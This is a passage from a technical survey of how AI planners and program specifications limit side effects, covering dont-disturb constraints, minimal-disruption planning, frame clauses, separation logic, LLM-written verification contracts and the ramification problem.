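Weld and Etzioni describe their paper as a "call to arms" and end it with a long list of open problems. One is the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. They suggest adding an argument that names whose actions a constraint covers, so that an agent could clean up after Sam, or after everyone. But the agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, and may tidy away something he is still using. They also expect users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

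Another problem is how much an agent may consume when its goal legitimately uses things up. Weld and Etzioni consider a "min-consume" constraint, which would tell the agent to use as little as possible of a valuable resource. They note that the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which is the difficulty they had avoided by rejecting utility functions. They also ask how an agent could trade one harm against another without heavy computation, and whether dont-disturb and restore are the right way to represent harm.

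Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000, studies agents that change their own plans as they learn. A revised plan may break a rule that the original obeyed, such as "Never delete a user's file", so Gordon's agents check the plan against the list of rules before they start work and again after every revision. The check searches through all the states the plan can reach, and with several agents the computation required grows exponentially with their number. To reduce this work, Gordon proves that some kinds of revision can never break certain kinds of rule, so the agent can skip the check. After other revisions, the agent rechecks only the part of the plan that the change affects. In Gordon's tests, one of these partial checks was up to half a billion times faster than checking the whole plan again.

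### Putting every fluent on the list

Dont-disturb and restore still require somebody to write the sentence *C*. Klassen and McIlraith (2021) removed that step by treating every fluent as worth preserving. They developed the idea with Christian Muise and Jarvis Xu in the 2022 paper. Their planner counts the side effects of each plan and chooses a plan with the fewest, but it doesn't forbid changes.

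A small delivery task in *Planning with Minimal Disruption* shows why Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) couldn't forbid every change. A truck at location C must take a green package from C to A and a blue package from B to C. In one plan, the truck fetches the blue package first and finishes at A. In the other, which is equally long, it delivers the green package first and finishes back at C.

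Under the STRIPS definition, the first plan has four side effects: the green package is no longer at C, the blue package is no longer at B, the truck is no longer at C, and the truck is now at A. The second plan has only the two that concern the packages. These count as side effects because the goal specifies only where each package should end up, but they are *necessary* side effects because a package can't be in two places at once. A dont-disturb constraint on every fluent would therefore make the task impossible.

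A rule that forbids every unnecessary side effect can make a task impossible. On the full disk, neither losing the papers nor losing the cache is necessary, so the rule would protect both and the agent could not free any space. Pozanco and colleagues make a similar point about larger delivery tasks, where nobody can tell in advance which trucks can be required to end up where they started without making the task unsolvable.

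An agent can sometimes detect an unavoidable side effect before it chooses a plan. Planning programs often compute *landmarks*, which are conditions that every successful plan must make true at some point. Klassen and McIlraith show that if a landmark is false at the start and isn't part of the goal, every plan will cause that change, at least temporarily. They suggest that if the change is dangerous, the agent might not pursue the task at all.

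### How the count works

Klassen and McIlraith's 2021 method uses *soft goals*, which are optional conditions that add to a plan's score if met. A plan earns one point for each fluent that keeps its starting value, excluding fluents that the goal requires to change. Actions don't lower the score, so the plan with the most points has the fewest side effects.

The 2022 version turns the points into costs, so that any planner that minimises cost can do the work. It adds some bookkeeping to the original problem:

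1. The agent plans with its normal actions, all of them free, until it reaches the goal.
2. A special "end" action then stops it from using those actions again.
3. For each fluent outside the goal, the planner must take one of two new actions. One is free but is available only if the fluent has its starting value. The other costs 1 and is available only if the value has changed.
4. The plan is complete when the planner has dealt with every fluent.

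The total cost of a plan is its number of side effects. In the delivery task, the first plan has 4 side effects and the second has 2, so the planner returns the truck to C although nobody asked it to.

The number of side effects depends heavily on how the model divides up the world. Suppose the disk holds 12 papers and 3,000 small cache files, the model has one fluent for each file, and the agent must delete one group or the other. Deleting the papers causes 12 side effects and deleting the cache causes 3,000, so a planner that minimises the count will delete the papers.

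Klassen and McIlraith acknowledge that their count does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They suggest that a designer could give some fluents more weight, such as the one for a broken vase. That would fix the disk example, but the designer would then have to choose which fluents get more weight, which amounts to writing a weighted protection list.

The count also compares only the first and last states, so it misses a door left open during a shopping trip. Klassen and McIlraith propose adding up the changes after every action instead. The shopper's quick plan has seven steps: open the door, go out, walk to the shop, buy the groceries, walk back, go in, and lock the door. The door is open after six of them. A careful shopper also locks the door on leaving and opens it again on returning, which makes nine steps, but the door is open after only four.

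If only the door counts, the careful plan wins with the lower total, four against six. Counting every fluent adds the shopper's absence from the house, which lasts four steps in the quick plan and six in the careful one, so the plans tie at ten. Any other change that lasts as long as the absence would then favour leaving the door open, unless the designer gives the door extra weight.

A dont-disturb constraint can handle this case better. The constraint dont-disturb(locked(door) ∨ at-door(shopper)) allows the door to be unlocked only while the shopper is standing at it, whereas requiring the door to stay locked at all times would keep the shopper indoors. It rules out the quick plan and permits the careful one. The constraint is short and quick to check, but someone has to anticipate the problem with the door in order to write it.

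Minimising the count also takes a lot of computation, much as Weld and Etzioni expected of min-consume. Pozanco and colleagues tested a similar method, which adds the number of changed fluents to the ordinary cost of a plan, on 1,847 standard planning tasks with a 30-minute limit on each. An ordinary planner found a lowest-cost plan for 948 of them. When each changed fluent added 1 to the cost, the planner solved only 123.

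A rougher method solved 893. It penalizes each action for the changes it makes to the starting state and keeps the penalty even if a later action reverses them, so it sometimes chose a more disruptive plan than the ordinary planner did.

The exact method found a less disruptive plan than the ordinary planner in only 10 to 37 per cent of the tasks that both solved, depending on how much weight it gave to changes. The improvement could be large. In one task about pointing satellites, a plan with a cost of 12 instead of 9 reduced the number of changes from eight to three.

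### Listing what others must still be able to do

Klassen and colleagues (2022) also tried listing goals that other agents must still be able to reach after the robot has finished, because whether a side effect is harmful often depends on whom it affects.

Their example is a grid with a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon. The truck wants to reach a factory, but it leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter oily cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from all three. It can clean up to three cells on the way, which is enough to keep two of the goals within reach, either the tree and the fountain or the tree and the wood. Keeping all three within reach would require cleaning four cells.

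Each entry in the list pairs a goal with the agent who may want it, and each pair has a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals that their agents can no longer reach after the plan is carried out. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that the agent will act next with that goal, the chosen plan is the one least likely to obstruct whoever acts next.

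To compute the score, the planner first reaches the truck's own goal and saves the resulting state. It then acts as each of the other agents in turn, starting from the saved state each time, and tries to reach that agent's goal. Each failure adds a penalty equal to that goal's weight.

A stricter version lists the other agents' existing plans as well as their goals. The truck might block the raccoon's usual route to the fountain but leave another one open. The raccoon could then still reach its goal, but it would have to find a new route.

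Klassen and colleagues compared these methods on the wildlife grid and on problems adapted from three standard planning domains. The table totals their results for ten problems and omits two that only repeat another problem with irrelevant objects added. The lists contained 52 plans and 27 goals in total.

| What the planner minimised | Fluents changed | Others' plans blocked (of 52) | Others' goals blocked (of 27) |
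|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Reducing the number of changed fluents by about a third did little for the other agents. On the wildlife grid, it cut the changes from 17 to 13, but all three animal goals were still out of reach. In one problem about robots painting floor tiles, it cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimising blocked goals left only one goal out of reach across all ten problems, which the truck couldn't avoid blocking with three cleaned cells.

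These are small problems, and Klassen and colleagues chose the domains because agents could easily get in each other's way. They caution that the results depend heavily on the details of each domain. Still, the wildlife and floor-tile cases show that making fewer changes does not always reduce harm.

The methods were slow even at this size. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem. Minimising changed fluents took between 6 and 20 seconds, and minimising blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, excluding the time to set up the modified problems. Irrelevant objects slowed them further, because each one adds fluents to the count. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in a storage problem, the time to minimise changed fluents rose from 7 seconds to 164. The time to minimise blocked goals rose only from 16 seconds to 54, because the list of goals did not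 grow.

A list of goals also has gaps. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot might disrupt its surroundings even more to preserve the listed goals, and so make unlisted ones impossible to achieve. Their method accounts for only the next agent to act, not a series of later ones, and assumes that other agents wait until the robot has finished.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for agents that learn from rewards. The agent receives an extra reward at the end that depends on how well other agents can expect to do from then on. In one of the paper's formulas, the agent loses reward for worsening others' prospects but gains nothing for improving them, much as a dont-disturb constraint forbids new violations without requiring repairs.

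Their example shows how the weights change the agent's behavior. An agent, Alice and Bob each want to reach an exit, and each loses one point per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. If the agent ignores Alice's interests, it tramples the flowers. If it gives her interests the same weight as its own, it walks around the garden. If it gives them ten times the weight, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everyone out, and Bob has to take the longer path too.

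## Program specifications that say nothing else changes

Forbidding every change can make a planner's task impossible. Programmers who want to prove their software correct avoid this by listing the few things each procedure may change. Everything else must stay the same, and a machine checks that it does. These permission lists are the best evidence that an explicit list can bound side effects.

A *procedure* is a named piece of a program that other pieces can run. Its *specification* normally has a precondition, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must be true once it finishes. Like a planner's goal, the postcondition describes the desired result but leaves out what must not change.

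### Enrolling a student

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, gave examples of specifications that had become long, awkward and hard to change. They attributed this to specification writers having no simple way to say that a procedure changes nothing beyond what they specify. They published a longer version in 1995. Their running example is a procedure that enrols a student in a course.

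In a simplified version, a university keeps five tables: who is enrolled in which course, the size of each course, students' grades, the fees they owe, and who teaches what. The procedure enrol(*st*, *crs*) has the precondition that the course has a free place and the student isn't already in it. With a prime marking a value after the procedure has run, the postcondition is

enrolled′(*st*, *crs*) ∧ size′(*crs*) = size(*crs*) + 1

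Suppose Logic has 11 students and the registrar enrols Ann. Afterwards Ann must be in Logic and its size must be 12. A procedure that does this, drops Bob from History and wipes every grade in the university also meets the specification, because the postcondition doesn't mention Bob or the grades. Ruling that out takes five more clauses:

- enrolled′(*s*, *c*) = enrolled(*s*, *c*) for every student and course except the pair *st* and *crs*
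- size′(*c*) = size(*c*) for every course except *crs*
- grade′(*s*, *c*) = grade(*s*, *c*) for every student and course
- fees′(*s*) = fees(*s*) for every student
- teacher′(*c*) = teacher(*c*) for every course

So the specification has two clauses about what the procedure does and five about what it leaves unchanged. With 20 procedures, the five tables would need as many as 100 clauses about what stays unchanged, and a sixth table, for library loans, could require another 20. Frame axioms became so numerous for the same reason, since their number grew with the number of actions times the number of fluents.

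### Three shorthands

Specification languages already had ways to shorten this.

| Language | What the author writes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Ξ before the name of a group of variables | Every variable in the group keeps its value. (Δ means that they may change.) |
| VDM | "rd" or "wr" before each variable the procedure uses | The procedure may only read the "rd" variables, but may also change the "wr" ones. |
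| Larch | "modifies at most" and a list | Nothing outside the list may change. |

In Larch, the clause "modifies at most enrolled, size" replaces the clauses about grades, fees and teachers. It would also forbid changes to the library loans, even though its author did not know about them.

The clauses about other students and other courses are harder to remove. A list that names whole tables lets the procedure change any row in them, so it could still drop Bob from History. The specification must either keep the two clauses or name single entries, such as the size of *crs*.

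### Where the clauses break

Borgida and his co-authors found three situations in which these shorthands fail, and the enrolment system can illustrate all of them.

A procedure may do different things in different conditions. Suppose enrol puts the student on a waiting list when the course is full. The permission list now has to contain the enrolments, the sizes and the waiting lists, because the procedure sometimes changes each of them. But the list applies to every run, so it would allow the procedure to remove a student from Logic when the course is full, or scramble the waiting list when it has room. To prevent this, the author has to write out again, for each condition, which of the listed tables must stay the same.

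Joining two specifications also causes trouble. Suppose that a second procedure, bill, adds 200 to a student's fees and "modifies at most fees". An author who wants a registration procedure that does both jobs might join the specifications with "and". The enrolment half then requires the fees to stay the same, while the billing half requires them to rise by 200, so no program can satisfy both. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints can't conflict like this, but here one procedure's postcondition requires a change that the other's frame clause forbids. The author has to remove both frame clauses, join what remains and write a new, longer list.

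*Subclasses* cause the third kind of failure. In object-oriented programming, a subclass is a specialised version of a class, and it has to meet the parent's specification because code that works with the parent should also work with the subclass. If a laboratory course is a subclass of course, enrolling a student in one may also have to reserve a bench. The parent's clause allows changes only to enrolments and sizes, and it couldn't have listed benches because the program had none when the clause was written. The laboratory course must therefore either break the clause or enrol the student without reserving a bench.

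The proposed remedy attaches the list to the variable instead of the procedure. Each variable's list gives the procedures that may change it, and when. If Ann's fees have changed, somebody ran bill, pay or refund for her. If she has joined Logic, somebody ran enrol for her while Logic had room. These rules are explanation closure axioms, which Reiter was also using for planning.

The statement about each variable can now include conditions, so it can handle a full course. Enrol and bill describe only their own effects, so they can be joined without contradiction. Benches get their own statement, which leaves the parent class unchanged. Another benefit, noted in the 1995 version, is that writing these statements reminds specification writers of things they forgot. For example, someone listing everything that can change the fees will probably wonder whether withdrawing from a course should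 produce a refund.

As with Reiter's axioms, the price is that the author must know every procedure in the system, including any that other people add.

### The frame rule

Tables with different names occupy different storage, so changing one doesn't change another. A *pointer* is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell. Two pointers with different names, however, may hold the same address. If a procedure may change only the cell that *x* points to, the cell that *y* points to is protected only if *x* and *y* hold different addresses.

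Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, puts this information into the specification. Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, writes *x* ↦ 3 when *x* points to a cell containing 3, and *x* ↦ − when the contents don't matter. The command [*x*] := 4 stores 4 in the cell that *x* points to. Its specification, with the precondition on the left and the postcondition on the right, is

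{*x* ↦ −} [*x*] := 4 {*x* ↦ 4}

Suppose that *y* points to a cell containing 3, and the author wants to prove that it still does afterwards. Older logics had a rule that let the author add any fact to both sides with an ordinary "and", provided the command didn't assign to any variable in that fact. This command assigns to a cell, not to *y*, so the rule would allow the addition, but two cases show why it shouldn't.

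| Addresses | Before | After [*x*] := 4 | Does *y* still point to 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* is 10, *y* is 42 | Cell 10 holds 7, cell 42 holds 3 | Cell 10 holds 4, cell 42 holds 3 | Yes |
| *x* and *y* are both 10 | Cell 10 holds 3 | Cell 10 holds 4 | No |

Separation logic adds a stricter "and", written ∗. The formula *p* ∗ *r* is true if memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying *p* and the other satisfying *r*. O'Hearn's *frame rule* is then

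from {*p*} *c* {*q*}, infer {*p* ∗ *r*} *c* {*q* ∗ *r*}

provided that the command *c* assigns nothing to the variables in *r*. Taking *r* to be *y* ↦ 3 gives

{*x* ↦ − ∗ *y* ↦ 3} [*x*] := 4 {*x* ↦ 4 ∗ *y* ↦ 3}

The precondition excludes the case in which both addresses are 10, so the conclusion is sound. Because *r* can describe any amount of memory, the same step can protect one cell or a million.

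The rule works because a proof in separation logic also shows that the command doesn't crash. If *y*'s cell were removed from memory before the command ran, any attempt to read, overwrite or release that cell would cause a crash. But the proof shows that the command runs safely with *x*'s cell alone, so it can't touch *y*'s. The precondition therefore serves as a permission list for both reading and writing, and nobody has to write a separate one.

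O'Hearn's 2019 review, also called *Separation Logic*, applies the frame rule to a procedure that deletes a tree of records by deleting the left branch, then the right branch, then the root. The procedure's specification mentions only the tree. While the procedure deletes the left branch, the right branch and the root are the *r* in the frame rule, so the proof doesn't need to state that deleting one branch leaves the other unchanged. O'Hearn named the rule after the frame problem in AI. By 2019, Facebook's bug-finding tool Infer, which uses separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month before the code reached users.

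Specifying what must not change is harder when structures share cells. Reynolds considers a procedure that copies a structure, with a specification that the original must still represent the same expression afterwards. Suppose one pointer leads to a structure representing ((3 · 4) · (5 · 6)), and another leads directly to its (5 · 6) part. The procedure could swap the contents of the two inner parts and relink them so that the whole still represents the same expression. The second pointer would then lead to (3 · 4). This would still meet the specification, which covers only the expression the original represents and not the contents of its cells. Reynolds therefore strengthens the specification to require that every property true of the existing memory beforehand remains true.

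### Lists that grow with the program

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a list closer to Larch's. Each method that changes existing objects has a *modifies* clause naming the ones it may change, but objects the method creates need not be listed. With the clause "modifies crs", enrol may change the course it received but no other existing course. It could still change that course's teacher, unless the postcondition forbids it or the clause names only a different field.

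A fixed list can't name objects that don't exist yet, such as the records a course adds to a chain as students enrol. *Dynamic frames*, which Ioannis Kassios proposed in 2006, solve this by letting the clause name a variable that holds a set of objects. The program adds each new record to the set. A laboratory course can put its benches in its own set, so the parent's clause covers them without mentioning them. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg built a logic around similar sets, called regions, in which a frame condition lists what a command may read and allocate as well as write.

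This flexibility leaves part of the proof to the caller. A clause that allows changes to "everything in this course's set" protects Ann's fees only if they aren't in the set, and the caller must prove that separately.

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, argues that programmers shouldn't have to write frame clauses. His method in *Framing the frame problem* uses the postcondition to infer what a program may change. It then computes what the program actually changes, taking account of pointers that share an address, and compares the two. For enrol, the postcondition mentions enrolments and sizes, so a change to the grades would be an error.

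A reader replied to Meyer that the real difficulty is that much of what ought to stay the same, such as properties that a later subclass introduces, can't be expressed in the program's vocabulary. That objection also applies to written frame clauses, but it is easier to overlook when the clauses are inferred, because nobody writes the list.

### Frame clauses written by language models

Writing specifications takes experts a lot of time, and language models now do some of this work. Specifications for C programs are usually written in ACSL. *AutoACSL* (2026) defines ACSL's *assigns* clause as a list of the memory locations a function is permitted to change. A program called Frama-C tries to prove that the code complies with the specification.

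Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, show how such a proof can succeed and still mislead. Their example is a function that adds two numbers stored at *buf* and writes the total to *eaten*. An existing tool, Preguss, used a language model to produce the clause "assigns \*eaten", meaning that only the cell *eaten* points to may change, and Frama-C proved the whole contract. But if *buf* holds 3 and 5, and the caller passes the address of the 5 as *eaten*, the function copies the 3 over the 5 in the caller's data. It then adds the second number, which is now also 3, and gets 6 instead of 8.

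The function changed only the cell at *eaten*, as its list allowed, but the caller also used that cell under another name. The contract needed a further precondition that the two areas of memory don't overlap.

AutoFraming first analyses the code, without relying on the language model, to find which locations the function writes, which areas must not overlap, and which inputs affect each written value. It turns the results into fixed clauses. The model then writes the rest of the contract and repairs it when Frama-C reports a failure, but the software rejects any repair that weakens the fixed clauses. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 84 functions from real systems, including an embedded operating system and a parser for security certificates.

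| Method | Functions with an error-free frame (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Preguss | 28 |
| Language model with repairs, no code analysis | 53 |
| AutoFraming with GPT-5.2 | 77 |
| AutoFraming with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 |

Preguss's contracts had looked much better by the usual measure, since Frama-C could prove 94 per cent of the individual conditions in them. "Error-free" is a demanding standard because a contract also fails if it omits the inputs that each written value depends on, even if its list of writable locations is right. Many of the failures in the reduced versions of AutoFraming came from such omissions. Others came from errors in the list itself, including one function that wrote two outputs under a clause allowing no changes. The test also left out functions whose contracts need more complex definitions, and Preguss succeeded on only 3.3 per cent of those.

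A more basic limitation is that AutoFraming derives the list from the code. If an enrol function wiped the grades, the analysis would find that write, add the grades to the list and help to prove the contract. Anyone who read the clause could see the unwanted change, but the proof wouldn't flag it. The list can catch a side effect only if it comes from what somebody wanted, as in Meyer's scheme, where the postcondition supplies it.

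Separation logic has been harder for language models. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o complete specifications for 303 C functions, each described in three ways. VeriFast, a checker for separation logic, accepted 31.4 per cent of the 2,727 results. The rate was 51 per cent for functions with simple uses of memory but only 11 per cent for those with loops. All three models were well behind the best available by 2026, so current models would probably do better.

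In about half of the errors that Fan and colleagues examined, the proof needed a piece of memory that the specification hadn't made available at that point. These are omissions from a permission list, and the checker rejects functions that have them. Weakened specifications are more worrying, because the checker may accept them. When the models worked from descriptions in ordinary English, 114 of 909 results guaranteed less than the description required.

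Newer models do very well on Dafny. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2 per cent of 110 programs, in two attempts on average. That figure covers preconditions, postconditions and proof hints, with no separate result for modifies clauses. Here too, some programs passed verification with postconditions that were too weak, which ordinary tests exposed. *DafnyPro* (2026) reached 86 per cent on a larger set of 782 programs, but the specifications were already supplied, so its score measures skill at finding proofs and doesn't show how well a model decides what may change.

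### What a proved frame guarantees

*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines two meanings of "nothing else changes." Under the *observational* definition, every location not on the list has the same value when the function finishes as when it started. Under the *operational* definition, the function never writes to a location that is not on the list.

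Suppose that *h* is not on the list and starts at 0, and a function sets it to 99 and then back to 0. The function satisfies the observational definition but not the operational one. If nothing else is running, the caller can't tell that *h* changed. But another part of the program running at the same time could read the 99.

Checking either version takes little computation compared with planning. Wang and colleagues built an observational check into the verifier ESBMC and compared it with CBMC, which checks every write. For a function that could change one of five global variables, ESBMC had to prove five conditions, whether the function contained one write or 500. The number for CBMC rose from 22 to 521, though it still finished in under a second. The observational check loses this advantage in programs with many global variables, because it needs a condition for each one that must stay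 the same.

The check also finds side effects that testing the result would miss. Wang and colleagues planted a write to an unlisted variable in a correct function. Verifying the whole program against its intended result did not detect the write, because the result didn't depend on that variable, but the frame check rejected the function.

Even so, the guarantee covers only the memory the tool tracks. ESBMC's frame check ignores the heap (memory that a program requests while running) and global variables that hold pointers. The verifier also checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so the result is unconditional only if it can show that no loop runs longer. Wang and colleagues verified their version of the frame rule in the proof checker Lean, but for a simplified model of memory, not for ESBMC's own code.

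All of these methods need the code of the procedure, but a frame can also bind programs that nobody has analysed. An operating system's *kernel* is the core program that controls what other programs can access. For a small kernel called seL4, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved upper limits on what may be written and on how access rights may grow. A computer checked the proof, which applies to the kernel's C code. Even a badly written or hostile application on seL4 can't change data it has no authority to change. This guarantee comes closest to what the user with the full disk needed, because it doesn't depend on the application's own model of what its actions do.

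According to seL4's own account of its proofs, the theorem keeps two components apart only if whoever sets up the system gives neither of them write access to the other. Limiting what an application can write does not guarantee that it can't block another's use of resources or learn another's secrets, and separate theorems cover those properties.

A frame also does not limit *running time*. In Reynolds's basic notation, a program that never finishes satisfies any postcondition, because the postcondition applies only when the program stops. Reynolds's second notation requires the program to stop eventually, but an enrolment that took a week would still pass. The frame does not limit *energy* use either, because the specification has no variable for time or energy. An author could add a variable that counts steps and set a limit on it, but would have to think of doing so.

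Proofs also miss effects outside the modelled memory. If enrol emails Ann's parents, every unlisted table keeps its value, so the proof succeeds unless somebody has included outgoing mail among the variables. The frame rule also relies on writes to one memory cell leaving the others unchanged, but in some memory chips, rapid repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows.

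## Indirect effects of permitted actions

A proof about the enrolment system doesn't cover the email to Ann's parents because the specification doesn't represent outgoing mail. An agent can also miss a change that its own information implies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea and records the cup's new location. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and its recorded location is now wrong, even though the robot knew where the spoon was and that the cup had moved.

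The spoon's move is an *indirect effect*, a change that follows from an action's direct effects together with the laws of the domain. Here the law is that things travel with their container. The *ramification problem* is how to represent and infer such effects. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2010) credits the problem to Finger's 1987 work. According to *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997), the thesis that inspired the name had a slightly different aim, using a goal's logical consequences to narrow the search for a plan.

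Writing every indirect effect into each action's description soon becomes impractical. Thielscher imagines someone flipping a switch, which turns off a light, so that somebody walks into a chair in the dark. The chair falls into a television, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. Even without such accidents, if one main switch feeds *n* circuits, each with its own switch and bulb, fully describing what flipping the main switch does takes a separate description for each combination of switch positions. That makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

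A few general laws can replace all of these. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives the example of a large C program. It's hard to list how changing the value at one pointer affects the values at all the others, but those effects follow from the short law that pointers to the same memory location have the same value. The law also applies to every action, including any added later. The difficulty is getting a program to draw the right conclusions from it.

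### The suitcase with two latches

The obvious method is to write down the laws and assume that, after each action, the world changes only as much as the laws require. A suitcase shows why this fails. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that laws about which fluents are true together are too weak to determine indirect effects. The suitcase, which became a standard example of the point, is open exactly when both of its latches are up:

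up(left) ∧ up(right) ↔ open

At the start, the right latch is up, the left latch is down and the suitcase is closed. Someone flips the left latch up. If nothing else changed, both latches would be up with the suitcase closed, which would break the law. So something else has to change, and either of two single changes would satisfy the law.

| | Left latch | Right latch | Suitcase | Further change |
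|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Down | Up | Closed | |
| Expected result | Up | Up | Open | The suitcase opens |
| Unwanted result | Up | Down | Closed | The right latch drops |

As in the Yale shooting problem, minimising change gives no reason to prefer the sensible result. So if the right latch is on a protection list, a cautious agent will refuse to touch the left one, because it can't prove that the right one will stay up.

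The law is true. Thielscher, using a similar example of a lamp with two switches, explains the mistake as confusing evidence with causes. Someone who finds the left latch up and the suitcase closed can conclude that the right latch is down, but flipping the left latch doesn't push the right one down.

Writing the law in only one direction is not enough to fix this. McIlraith (1997), in *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, considers a power plant where water flows if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply work. When someone turns on the pump, minimising change allows three results, because each satisfies the law with one further change: the water flows, the pump breaks or the power supply breaks.

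### Rules with a direction

Lin's repair was to add causes to the logic. The statement Caused(*p*, *v*, *s*) means that something causes fluent *p* to have the truth value *v* in situation *s*. The suitcase then gets a rule that runs one way, from the latches to the lid:

up(left) and up(right) hold in *s* → Caused(open, true, *s*)

The program assumes that the rules give all the causes there are. It then applies an axiom much like Reiter's successor-state axiom, writing *s*′ for the situation after the action:

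*F* holds in *s*′ ↔ Caused(*F*, true, *s*′) ∨ (*F* holds in *s* ∧ ¬Caused(*F*, false, *s*′))

Flipping the left latch causes it to be up. The right latch was already up and no rule causes it to be down, so it stays up, which rules out the unwanted result. With both latches up, the suitcase is caused to be open. Also in 1995, McCain and Turner's *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* proposed a related test that keeps minimal change and adds the requirement that every change have a cause.

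When a colleague asked about Lin's predicate, Grünwald objected that it's unclear what has to happen in the real world for something to count as "caused", and doubted that a suitcase is open merely because its latches are up. The complaint about the word is fair, but it doesn't affect the prediction about the right latch, which requires only that no rule would move that latch.

Thielscher's method computes the direct effects of an action, treats the result as an intermediate state, and applies causal rules one at a time until the state satisfies every law. A program generates these rules from the laws and a statement of which fluents can influence which others, so nobody has to write them by hand. For the suitcase, the statement would be that each latch can influence the lid and that nothing else influences anything. The program would then produce four rules: raising either latch opens the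 suitcase if the other latch is up, and lowering either latch closes it.

The ten circuits need 40 such rules in place of 2,048 descriptions, and flipping the main switch triggers at most ten of them. A new law adds rules without changing the old ones. The number of rules grows exponentially in the worst case, when the laws connect many fluents, but Thielscher argues that in large domains each law usually involves only a few.

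Lin's 2003 program turns causal rules into ordinary STRIPS descriptions. In a world of three blocks, a person writes only one effect for stacking block 1 on block 2, that 1 is on 2, and the program works out that 1 is no longer on the table and that the top of 2 is no longer clear. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a person to write out such changes for every action, so a program like Lin's would remove much of that work. Another of Lin's rules is that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is. The same kind of rule covers the spoon in the cup and the files in a folder.

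None of these methods can discover a law. Thielscher notes that nobody can expect a program to derive an effect if nothing in its description of the world suggests it.

### Emptying the cache

Suppose the user with the full disk has a paper in which two figures link to images in the browser cache instead of using copies. Emptying the cache directly deletes the cached files, and it also has several indirect effects, such as leaving the paper without those figures.

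| Change | Why it happens | Does the user mind? |
|---|---|---|
| The cached files are gone | The agent deletes them | No |
| Disk use falls below 90 per cent | There are fewer files | No, this is the goal |
| The cache folder's "last modified" date changes | The file system updates it when a file leaves the folder | No |
| Some web pages load slowly at first | The browser has to download them again | Hardly |
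| The paper prints without two figures | The paper refers to images that no longer exist | Yes |

A protection list that reads "no paper's file may change" allows all of this, because the file containing the paper's text stays the same. A better entry is "every paper must print as it does now". Emptying the cache breaks that rule, even though the command doesn't name or delete any paper. The protection list is still one sentence long, but for the agent to notice the violation, somebody must also supply the law that a paper prints properly only if the images it refers to exist. A planner with that law can predict the damage and copy the two images somewhere safe first.

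A permission list has the opposite problem, because it rules out the indirect effects of permitted changes unless it includes them too. Suppose that, apart from the goal, only the cached files may change. Deleting a cached file also changes the folder's date, which isn't on the list, so the task is impossible. Whoever writes the list can add the date, then the browser's speed, and then any other effects they discover. Borgida and colleagues' frame clauses fail in the same way when enrolling a student in a laboratory course must also reserve a bench.

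The author might instead write "the cached files may change, and so may anything that follows from that". This makes the task possible again, but it also permits the damage to the paper, which follows from deleting the cache just as the new date does. Nothing in how the file system works distinguishes the two effects, because the difference lies in what the user cares about.

Combining a permission list with a protection list works better. The agent may delete cached files and cause any consequences of doing so, except changes to anything on the protection list, such as how the papers print. The family photos, which are on neither list, are safe from direct deletion because the agent has no permission to delete them, but they aren't protected from indirect damage.

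How much that leaves exposed depends on which effects the model lists as direct. If the only direct effect of "delete folder" is that the folder is gone, the loss of its contents is an indirect effect, and permission to delete the cache folder also covers the loss of any photos saved inside it. The same permission wouldn't cover that loss if the action's description listed the deletion of each file as a direct effect. The combined list is therefore only as good as the line between direct and indirect effects, and McCarthy doubted that everyday facts divide clearly into primary and secondary.

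### Where checking should stop

Emptying the cache also has effects that the table doesn't list, such as spinning up the drive, warming the room slightly and delaying the computer's other work. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about robots that have to decide which consequences to consider.

A robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it didn't work out that the bomb would come along, and the bomb explodes. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions before it moves. This robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers then teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences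 from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences it has judged irrelevant, when the bomb explodes.

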